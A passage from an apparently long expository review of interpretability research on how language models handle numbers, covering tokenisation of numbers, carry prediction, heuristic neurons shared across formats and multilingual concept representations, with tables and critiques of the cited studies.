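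Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, where such scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. They reconcile this with their own results by noting that the gap was also wider in their smaller models. For chess, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference is clearer in chess because many concepts in language are rare and closely tied to particular words, so a random network inherits them from the tokens, whereas a chess concept such as a fork need not be rare in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also makes comparisons with random baselines.

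## Does the size of a number token change what the model works out at each step?

Llama 3 writes 578 as a single token, while Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 write it as "5", "7" and "8". According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models also use single digits, and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Researchers usually treat this as a choice about how a model reads numbers, but it also affects how the model writes them, because the model has to work out each token it writes in one pass through its layers.

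### One choice among 1,000 or three among 10

Take 347 + 231 = 578. With one token per number, the model receives "347", "+", "231" and "=", and chooses its answer from 1,000 number tokens. With one token per digit, it receives eight tokens and makes three choices among ten digits, each time with the digits it has already written in view. Training minimises the surprisal of the correct tokens, which is

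whole-number loss = −log P(578)

digit loss = −log P(5) − log P(7 | 5) − log P(8 | 5, 7)

A model that guesses at random has the same total loss either way, log 1000 or about 6.9 nats.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that these are nevertheless different learning problems. They describe tokenisation as a form of output supervision, because it determines the unit on which training scores the model. They say the whole-number loss gives no partial credit for correct digits. This is true of confident mistakes. If the answer is in the 500s, training penalises a model that wrongly puts nearly all its probability on 579 as heavily as one that puts it on 123. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over 500 to 599 does get credit for the first digit, because its loss falls to log 100, or 4.6 nats. The total digit loss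 is the same for a model that predicts the first digit with certainty and spreads its probability evenly over the ten options for each of the other two.

The digit model has three advantages. It can leave the 7 and the 8 for later passes, each digit has its own loss, and it gets far more training on each of its ten output tokens than the other model gets on each of its thousand.

From this argument, Baeumel and colleagues derive the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model computes what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. At the "=" sign, a model that writes one digit at a time should therefore have computed only the first digit of the answer, while a model that writes whole numbers should have computed all three. Later positions read the hidden states at "=" through attention, so the loss on a later digit can still indirectly push the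 model to compute that digit early, although the later position can also compute it itself.

### Reading one way and writing another

Ordinary models use the same tokeniser for input and output. To separate the two, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers (four layers, about 3.4 million parameters) from scratch on sums of up to 999. All the models shared a vocabulary containing every number from 0 to 999, so a model could read digits and write whole numbers, or the reverse. The loss covered only the answer.

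They wrote the numbers lowest digit first, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This lets a model add the way people do on paper, because each digit of the answer depends only on its own column and the columns before it. They trained 720 models, with ten random starting points for each of 18 training settings in each of the four conditions. Each model saw about 51 million examples, but only 500,500 different sums exist. The 500 held-out test sums therefore measure how well a model fills gaps, not whether it can handle larger numbers.

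The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints in each condition. The last column shows the average for the four best checkpoints from a second experiment with the digits in normal order.

| Model reads | Model writes | Whole answer right (%) | Units digit right (%) | Whole answer right, normal order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 | 99.8 | 95.7 |
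| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.9 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format drives the differences in performance and that the input format hardly matters. Their training curves support this for the setting they plot, where models that wrote numbers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably regardless of input format, while models that wrote whole numbers as single tokens did not.

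Judging by the accuracies in the table, however, input and output matter about equally, and accuracy falls sharply only when both are whole numbers. With the digits reversed, changing the output from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.1 points if the model reads digits and by 13.3 points if it reads whole numbers. Making the same change to the input lowers accuracy by 1.4 points if the model writes digits and by 13.6 points if it writes whole numbers.

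These figures describe the best runs, which the researchers selected for probing, so they are weak evidence about a typical run. But the plotted curves are selective too, since they show only one learning rate. In the two mixed conditions, all ten of the best checkpoints came from a rate ten times higher. At that higher rate, a model that reads digits can learn to write whole numbers almost perfectly.

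The last row also shows roughly how noisy the results are. For a model that reads and writes whole numbers, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so 85.3% and 89.9% are two measurements of the same task. The 4.6-point difference must come from the starting points, the settings and the choice of checkpoints. Models that wrote whole numbers did better when they read digits, by 13.6 points in the reversed order and 5.8 in the normal order. So the input format probably matters, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

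The size of a number token very likely changes what the model works out at each step. A model that reads 347 as one arbitrary symbol has to learn from the sums that 347 ends in 7, and Fu and colleagues found that training on sums of single-token numbers does little to teach a model this. In the worst condition, nearly every wrong answer had the wrong units digit, while the hundreds digit was right 96.4% of the time. Those models had apparently learned the size of the numbers better than their last digits.

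Writing a number as one token doesn't necessarily hurt performance. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that single digits worked better than ordinary subword tokens for numbers, although they used the most tokens. The paper's own scheme, BitTokens, encodes each number in a single token and did best when the models learned several tasks together.

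### What the model knows before it writes

The probe results support the output view better than the accuracies do. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden state at "=", just before the model starts writing. When the model wrote one digit at a time, starting with the units, a linear probe in the last layer could read the units digit. It found the tens digit only 11% to 12% of the time and the hundreds digit 10% to 18% of the time, where chance is 10%. When the model wrote whole numbers, the hidden state contained information about all three digits by the last layer. In models that also read whole numbers, the signal for the units digit was weak, though a small neural network could read it better than a linear probe.

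The models that write digits seem to compute them one at a time. After writing the units digit, a model can work out the tens digit by attending to the original numbers, so it doesn't need to store the tens digit in advance.

### When a carry has to be anticipated

People write the highest digit first, which makes addition harder for a model that writes one digit per token. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit depends on the last column. The units add to 12, and the carry turns the tens from 9 into 10, which turns the hundreds from 3 into 4. The loss at "=" still covers only the "4", but the model can't reliably predict that digit without using the other columns.

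When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in normal order, the probes detected more information about later digits. The table compares results from linear probes in the last layer of the models that wrote digits.

| Model reads | Second digit, reversed order (%) | Second digit, normal order (%) | Third digit, reversed order (%) | Third digit, normal order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 29 | 10 | 13 |
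| Whole numbers | 12 | 69 | 18 | 56 |

Their explanation for the increase is that training still rewards only the current digit, but the model has to compute something about the later digits to get that one right. The second digit is easier to read than the third, which makes sense because a carry more often starts in the neighbouring column than two columns away.

The input format has a large effect here, which the paper doesn't discuss. Both kinds of model got every test sum right, yet probes recovered the next digit far more easily from the model that took whole numbers as input. This may be because choosing the first digit only requires working out whether a carry arrives. A model that takes digits as input might do this by comparing columns, while computing most of the sum may be easier for a model that takes whole numbers. Probing for the carry itself would test this more directly than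 probing for the digits.

Pretrained models show a similar pattern. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) probed three models just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes identified the last digit at most 24% of the time but did better on the middle digit. In Llama 3 8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes identified every digit well.

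The researchers propose that the models predict carries by looking ahead one column. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, the models would have to look one column further, but they guess instead. Mistral and Gemma did struggle with these sums, such as 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398.

The rule is better at predicting which sums cause trouble than how often the models fail. The paper treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, which gives an expected accuracy of 18.5/19, or 97.4%, on the first digit. That is close to the models' scores of 94.6% to 98.0%, but it is too high because 9 is the most common sum and comes up in 10 of the 100 possible pairs. Guessing in those cases should give about 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, so it must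 get some information from beyond the next column.

Larger tokens only move this difficulty to the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, Llama has to write "223" before "016". The first token is "223" rather than "222" because a carry from the tens column passes through the hundreds column, where the digits add up to 9. Llama's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply for such sums, but not for sums where the carry came straight from the hundreds column.

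### Why the direction of grouping matters

In *Tokenization counts*, a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse, GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes at token boundaries. When commas grouped the digits from the right, it got only 25 of 1,300 sums wrong, and 24 of those answers were off by one in the last digit of an output token, where a carry from the next token would arrive.

GPT-3.5's standard grouping from the left caused a much larger problem. The two groupings split one of the study's examples, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, as follows.

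| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

Grouping digits from the right lines up the groups in the answer with those in the numbers being added. Grouping from the left misaligns them when the answer has an extra digit, so "830" in a number being added counts tens of thousands while "118" in the answer counts hundreds of thousands. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer, its accuracy with grouping from the left was only 8.25%. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. The regular errors suggest that GPT-3.5 was applying a procedure that broke down after the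 first token.

The controls help separate the effect of segmentation from that of notation. Grouping digits from the right worked about as well with "#" or "$" as with commas, so the familiar look of "8,302,080" was not the main reason for the improvement. Separators did not help when the digits were still grouped from the left, so the extra tokens weren't the reason either.

In another control, GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy when it first repeated the problem with the digits grouped from the right, but much less when it wrote only its answer that way. A trained model can evidently also depend on how its input is grouped, even if the output format did more to shape its training. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scored 84.4% with grouping from the left and 98.9% with grouping from the right. All the models in the study date from 2023, so these figures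 are now mainly of historical interest.

### Digits inside a whole-number token

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B represents the individual digits of numbers such as 578, even though it has a single token for 578 and could in principle treat it as indivisible. For each digit position, they trained a probe to place the digit on a circle like the ten-hour clock. On numbers up to 2,000 that the probes had not seen, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B.

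Probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases did much worse, and most scored no more than 20%. Bases 13 and 14 need only three digits for these numbers while base 10 needs up to four, so base 10 didn't score higher because it had fewer digits to get right. The written base therefore has the same kind of effect on both models' internal representations, although 578 is a single token in one model and three in the other.

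Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses these circles. They gave it sums such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn. Rotating the tens digit's circle, for example, should change 375 to 325. Llama wrote the exact number intended 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Replacing the number at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly have some effect, but the low success rate suggests that Llama also stores the number in other ways. The digit circles are compatible with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, since a wave that repeats every 100 numbers passes through the tens digits in order.

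Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that compute with the separate digits. For each neuron and each digit position, they calculated

Fisher score = variation between digit pairs / variation within each pair

A neuron scores high for the units position if it responds similarly to all sums with the same digits in the units column, such as 7 + 1, and differently to sums with other digits there. The high-scoring MLP neurons were tested with activation patching. For example, patching the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 changed the answer to 573. For addition, the table shows how often a patch changed only the intended digit.

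| Model | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

All three models have tokens for whole three-digit numbers, so their tokenisers don't separate the digits. The patches often fail, especially in the largest model, but some change one digit of the sum and leave the others alone, which would hardly be possible if the models treated the sum as a single quantity. The paper calls these groups of neurons circuits, though in Llama 3 8B they include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers.

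Most of the sums had no carries. When the researchers patched in the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, Llama was more likely to answer 572 than 582. The patch changed the units digit but did not carry the 1 into the tens digit, so Llama probably handles carries elsewhere.

The researchers also examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit, 70% to 90% of the neurons in the relevant layers were sensitive to the hundreds column. A large group was sensitive to the tens column in only four layers, and no neurons passed the threshold for sensitivity to the units column. This fits both the minimal computation hypothesis and a lookahead of one column. The 2026 paper on output supervision cites the Gemma result as a case of only one circuit, which leaves out the group sensitive to the tens.

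### Papers that don't mention the tokeniser

If the size of a number token changes the task, a comparison between Llama 3 and Qwen on arithmetic partly compares two different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning to see how often researchers take this into account. They searched paper titles from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 for words such as "math" and "number", then checked the full texts by hand.

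| How the paper treats number tokens | Papers |
|---|---|
| States how the models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens without saying so | 83 |
| Tests only one kind of model, without saying so | 20 |
| Unclear, because a tokeniser is not public | 6 |

Even the 11 papers that mention number tokens treat them as a way of representing input. Baeumel and colleagues don't claim that the other papers reached wrong conclusions, and the effect could be negligible in many of them. The effect is likely smaller when a model writes out its working, because the model can split a sum into steps and compute less before each token.

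## Is the same sum computed by the same neurons in symbols, words and code?

Llama 3 receives 228 as the same single token in an equation, a line of Python or a word problem about cookies. Only the surrounding text differs, and the model has to infer the operation from it. Prompts like these can test whether a model calculates the same way in each format while the number tokens stay the same size.

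### A bag of heuristics

Work on this question builds on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure or from memory. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare equations such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the performance.

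Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's response to pairs of numbers up to 300 and found that many neurons follow simple rules. Some respond when one of the numbers or the answer falls in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, which they might get from periodic patterns in number representations. Still others respond to a digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Neurons that respond to the answer often raise the scores of the number tokens that fit their rule. Those that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass this information to later layers instead.

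One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and one in layer 29 responds to answers that are multiples of 8. Both rules fit 228 − 68 = 160. The layer 29 neuron could respond before the model has the answer, because 228 and 68 both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so their difference is a multiple of 8. If a third neuron responded to answers ending in 0, and each neuron added one point to every number that fits its rule, 160 would get three points and every other number would get at most two.

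| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Multiple of 8 | Ends in 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 170 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 192 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No single neuron identifies 160, but 160 is the only number that gets all three points. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a bag of heuristics and place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. A real model adds up contributions from many more neurons. The contributions differ in strength, and neurons don't always respond when their rule applies.

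To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

So these neurons clearly matter, but their labels are less certain. To test whether a neuron follows a rule that fits k problems, Nikankin and colleagues took the k problems that the neuron contributed to most and required more than 60% of them to fit the rule. This threshold is demanding only for rules that fit a small share of problems. About half of all problems start with an even number, for example, so a neuron with no preference would score about 50% on the rule "the first number is even".

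### One operation in three formats

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same kind of neurons using arithmetic written as equations, word problems and Python code. They used three Llama 3 models, with about 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. The answer was always a single number token right after the prompt. For each format and operation, they ranked the neurons on 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly and ran further tests on another 100.

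To score each neuron, they patched in its activation from a different problem and measured

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other problem, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If the patch halves the probability of r from 80% to 40% and doubles that of r′ from 1% to 2%, the effect is 1. Measuring every neuron this way would be slow, so they first estimated the effects from gradients and then measured only the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer.

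The overlap between formats is the number of neurons in all three top lists divided by the number in at least one. It was greatest for lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank for longer lists, so the most important neurons are more likely to be shared by all three formats than lower-ranked ones.

In layers 16 onwards, Naganna and colleagues then kept only the shared neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. For addition and subtraction, this preserved nearly all of the right answer's score once the lists had 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. When they instead removed only the shared neurons, the score fell rapidly, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

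The measure is fairly lenient because it depends on the right answer's score as a fraction of the highest score of any token. That fraction can be close to 1 even if another number scores slightly higher and the model answers wrongly. More importantly, all attention heads and all layers before layer 16 worked normally in both tests. The shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest of the network has already interpreted the problem and brought the numbers to the last token.

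### Does a transfer repair the calculation or supply the answer?

When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run at the last token. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The published curves for the 8-billion-parameter model cover only failed equations, using activations from Python or word problems, so they don't show whether a failed word problem can be corrected in the same way.

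They conclude that most failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But copying activations from one format to the other would probably correct the answer in either case. Suppose the model calculates 17 × 24 = 408 correctly in Python but gets it wrong as an equation. In the Python run, many neurons in the late layers raise the score of the token "408". Copying their activations into the equation run raises that score there too, because the vector a neuron adds to the hidden state doesn't depend on the format. The answer would still come out as 408 even if the equation run had used quite different neurons or had never received the number 24.

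The choice of layers makes this a serious problem. Naganna and colleagues trained probes to read the answer from the hidden state at the last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probes first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats. The transfer copied activations at every layer from 16 onwards, so most of them came from layers where the answer was already forming or complete.

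Their design includes a control with mismatched donors, in which the activations come from a different pair of numbers, but their written results cover only matched donors and random neurons. If activations from 13 × 19 = 247 failed to correct 17 × 24, that would rule out the possibility that activations from any successful run put the neurons into a generally better state. It would not show that the matched transfer had repaired a calculation, because a transfer that simply supplies the answer should also fail when it supplies the wrong one. It would be more informative to check whether the model now answers 247, which would mean the neurons were carrying a finished answer.

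A better test would limit the transfer to layers 16 to 18, or to neurons that respond to a single number in the problem. If the later layers then produced 408 by themselves, the transfer would have supplied something they needed for the calculation. The single-digit patches by Baeumel and colleagues come closer to such a test.

The format of the answer may also explain much of the overlap between the lists. All three prompts require the same token, "408", and a neuron that raises the scores of numbers around 400 is useful however the problem is written. Nikankin and colleagues found that even the important neurons for two different operations overlapped by 54% on average when all the problems were equations. If the word problems had required an answer in words, the overlap might have been much smaller, because the model would have had to produce different tokens.

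### Do the shared neurons play the same role?

A neuron can be important in two formats but respond to different things in each, so Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, using the method from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They grouped the rules into families, such as "range of the answer" or "remainder of one of the numbers". The table shows how often a neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same label in all three formats, and how often it would if the labels were shuffled.

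| Operation | Exact agreement (%) | Agreement by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9 | 5.2 |
| Subtraction | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | 20.1 | 2.4 |
| Division | 24.8 | 2.1 |

The average exact agreement is only 30.6%, though this is a strict measure. A neuron can belong to several families, and the families assigned in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. Naganna and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that neurons have consistent roles across formats.

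In other respects, their method makes agreement too easy. The families don't record which numbers a neuron responds to, so a neuron that responds to answers of 150 to 180 in equations and 400 to 430 in Python would get the same label in both. For rules about the answer, the method also multiplies a neuron's response by the scores that its output vector gives to each number token. The output vector is the same in every format, so part of what determines the label is the same too. Shuffling labels between neurons doesn't correct for this. The agreement is real, but it is better evidence of which answers a neuron promotes than of what makes it respond.

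### Getting the numbers to the last token

Accuracy depends on the format even if the late neurons are largely shared. The table shows how many of the same 2,520 multiplications each model got right.

| Model | Equation (%) | Python (%) | Word problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

All three models did best in Python by a wide margin. If the late neurons are the same, the difference must come from their inputs, which depend on the attention heads and earlier layers that Naganna and colleagues left intact.

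Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied that part of the calculation in Llama 3 8B to find out how little communication between tokens the model needs for sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. For roughly the first half of the network, they replaced each token's hidden state with its average over many sums that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The hidden state for "42" therefore contained information about 42 and the type of problem, but none about 20 or 15. In layers 15 and 16, they let the last token receive information from the others. The rest of the calculation had to happen at the last token, without further input from the others.

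This restricted network solved nearly all the three-number additions that the full model could. Most of the 64 attention heads in the two layers were unnecessary, and three of the remaining heads each attended to one of the three numbers. Two of these three heads are also in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for adding two numbers, which makes the finding more convincing.

Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the same restrictions to other prompts. The table shows the full model's accuracy and how many of its correct answers the restricted network also got right.

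| Prompt | Full model, addition (%) | Restricted, addition (%) | Full model, subtraction (%) | Restricted, subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 96.2 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 98.7 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Question | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Instruction to add or subtract | 99.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 90.5 |
| Word problem | 99.8 | 0.5 | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| Python | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 2.0 |

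The route that works for equations also works for sentences that name the operation, but it fails almost completely for word problems and code. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs additional components to understand the text in those formats. That explanation is harder to support if the averages were taken over prompts that differed only in their numbers, as they were for equations, because such averages should preserve much of the information in the wording. The numbers may instead take a different route. In a program that sets a to 42, sets b to 20 and prints a + b, the model may first have to copy the 42 to the second "a". The restrictions prevent this because they allow only the last token to receive information from the others.

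This result is compatible with the shared late neurons, since the model could collect the numbers differently in each format and then use many of the same neurons to produce the answer. It also doesn't rule out an equally simple route for code in other layers, because Mamidanna and colleagues chose the restrictions to suit equations.

### Addition in a journal citation

Anthropic's researchers found the same addition components active in text that contains no written sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They replaced its MLP neurons with a larger set of units, called features, which resemble those of a sparse autoencoder. One group of features estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together they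 give 95. The same features were active when a user asked Claude the question in a chat.

The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in tables of astronomical observations and in academic references. One reference is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960. The year of a volume is therefore 1959 plus its number, so Claude has to add 36 to 1959 to predict 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9.

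This test is stronger than the transfer between formats in one respect. The researchers changed one step of the calculation instead of copying activations from a run that already contained the answer 1998, and the later layers produced a new year that fitted the change. The difference in format is also more extreme, since the citation contains neither a plus sign nor the number 1959.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at a line of code that tests the value of (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 directly raise the score of "9", but they also feed into the multiplication that leads to 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which use prevails. So the model can use the same addition features for a final answer and for an intermediate step.

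These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the replacement features reproduce the original model imperfectly. They also kept the original model's attention patterns fixed, and they leave open how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition and finds the numbers to add. Here too, the evidence for a common mechanism is strongest for the steps after the model has found the numbers.

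### Digits, number words and months

The experiments so far changed the text around the numbers but kept the numbers in Arabic numerals. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) changed the notation itself, comparing sequences of digits, number words and months in GPT-2 Small and Meta's Llama-2-7B. For GPT-2, they placed the items in short statements, such as a list of people born in February, March and April, which the model had to continue with May. They then removed one component of the model at a time and measured how much the correct next item's score fell relative to the score of the last item listed.

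The table shows this drop for some of the attention heads that mattered in all three kinds of sequence. In the second column, the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

| Model | Head | Apparent role | Digits (%) | Number words (%) | Months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.4 | Detects items in order | 33.2 | 34.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7.11 | Passes recent items to the last token | 41.6 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
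| GPT-2 Small | 9.1 | Favours the next item | 34.9 | 27.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.25 | Detects items in order | 29.2 | 21.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.17 | Favours the next item | 56.8 | 40.0 | 27.3 |

The attention heads that help with "2, 3, 4" also help with "two, three, four", which is good evidence that part of the computation does not depend on the notation. But the same heads also help with the months, which are different content, not another notation for numbers. They may therefore represent the idea of an ordered list without representing the quantity that "2" and "two" share.

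Lan and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on two-digit arithmetic after removing the attention heads of each sequence circuit. The model got 92% to 100% of the problems wrong, compared with 20% to 33% when they removed random heads. They infer that counting and arithmetic share circuits. But random heads are a weak comparison, because many of them do little in any task. Removing heads that are equally important for some task without numbers would be a fairer comparison, and would show how much of the damage is general.

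In GPT-2 Small, the next item in a sequence usually became the top prediction only after the MLP neurons of layer 9, and removing all of these neurons reduced performance by more than 90% on sequences of digits, number words and months. But the layer has thousands of MLP neurons, and different ones could handle each kind of sequence. Ranking them separately for "2, 3, 4" and "two, three, four", as Naganna and colleagues did for their three formats, would show whether the same individual neurons handle both notations.

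## Do different languages and scripts use the same internal representations?

The words "flower", "fleur" and "花" differ more than "two" and "2" do, because they belong to languages with different vocabularies and grammars, and the Chinese word also uses a different script. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet the model can translate "fleur" into Chinese. It might translate the French word into English first, use a representation that belongs to no particular language, or use a separate learned mapping for each pair of languages.

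### English words on the way to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to look for the intermediate steps. They gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" without one. Every Chinese word they used is a single token, as is its English counterpart, so they could rank both with the lens. In the largest model, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 of its 80 layers. The English word was then more probable until about layer 70, when the Chinese word overtook it. English also came first when the whole prompt was in Chinese and the task was to fill in a missing word, so the intermediate English step doesn't depend on a request to translate.

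Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers work with concepts that lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones, although the result looks like translation through English. An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state has one value for the concept of a flower and another for the output language, and the second value stays at 0 until the model specifies a language. Each word's score is the inner product of the hidden state and the word's output vector.

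| Hidden state | Score of "flower", vector (0.9, −0.4) | Score of "花", vector (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Concept and Chinese (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The logit lens would return "flower" even for a state that encodes only the concept and nothing specific to English. The English word ranks first only because training on mostly English text has tied its vector more closely to the concept than the vectors of equivalent words in other languages.

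Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely a hidden state h aligns with output vectors in general:

E² = average cos²(h, output vector) / average cos²(output vector, output vector)

A typical output vector has an E of about 1. The E of the hidden states stayed around 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to 0.3. Much of what the hidden states contain therefore doesn't correspond to any word, and the logit lens can't show it. That fits the idea of a concept space, but a model that translated into English would also have to store the context and the target language somewhere, so the measurement doesn't settle the question.

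### When English is not the main language

English evidently has no special role in a model's internal representations apart from its share of the training text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on different mixes of languages as they read Wikipedia text. When Llama 3 8B read Chinese, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the token itself from about layer 17 to layer 31, the second-to-last. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the model read English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) cites similar findings by Zhong and colleagues for two models with a lot of Japanese in their training data.

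The most informative case is BLOOM, a model trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages. Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in its middle layers, where the tokens nearest to the hidden states were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Yet across 5,260 pairs of English sentences and their Chinese translations, the two sentences in a pair had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This is a rather easy test, because a translation shares its topic, names and numbers with the original, while a random sentence usually doesn't. Still, the result suggests that a model can represent two languages similarly without using the words of either as an intermediate step.

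*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained with different proportions of English. It also reports shared representations and consistent circuits, even without a dominant language, and attributes them to the architecture. This result shows that a dominant language is unnecessary, but it doesn't by itself show that the architecture is responsible, since the need to fit many languages into one set of parameters could have the same effect.

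Wu and colleagues call the shared space a semantic hub, after a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates meaning from sight, hearing and other sources. They extend the idea to code, images, sound and arithmetic. In Llama 3, the hidden state for "5+3" was close to that for "five plus three", which isn't surprising because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already similar. But it was also closer to that for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. The logit lens result was weaker than for Chinese. When the model was about to write a numeral, the English number word was only about as probable as the numeral until layer 25, and less probable after that.

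### Moving a concept without its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a concept and its language can be changed independently inside a model. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

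| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | limone | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | libro | "book" in Italian |

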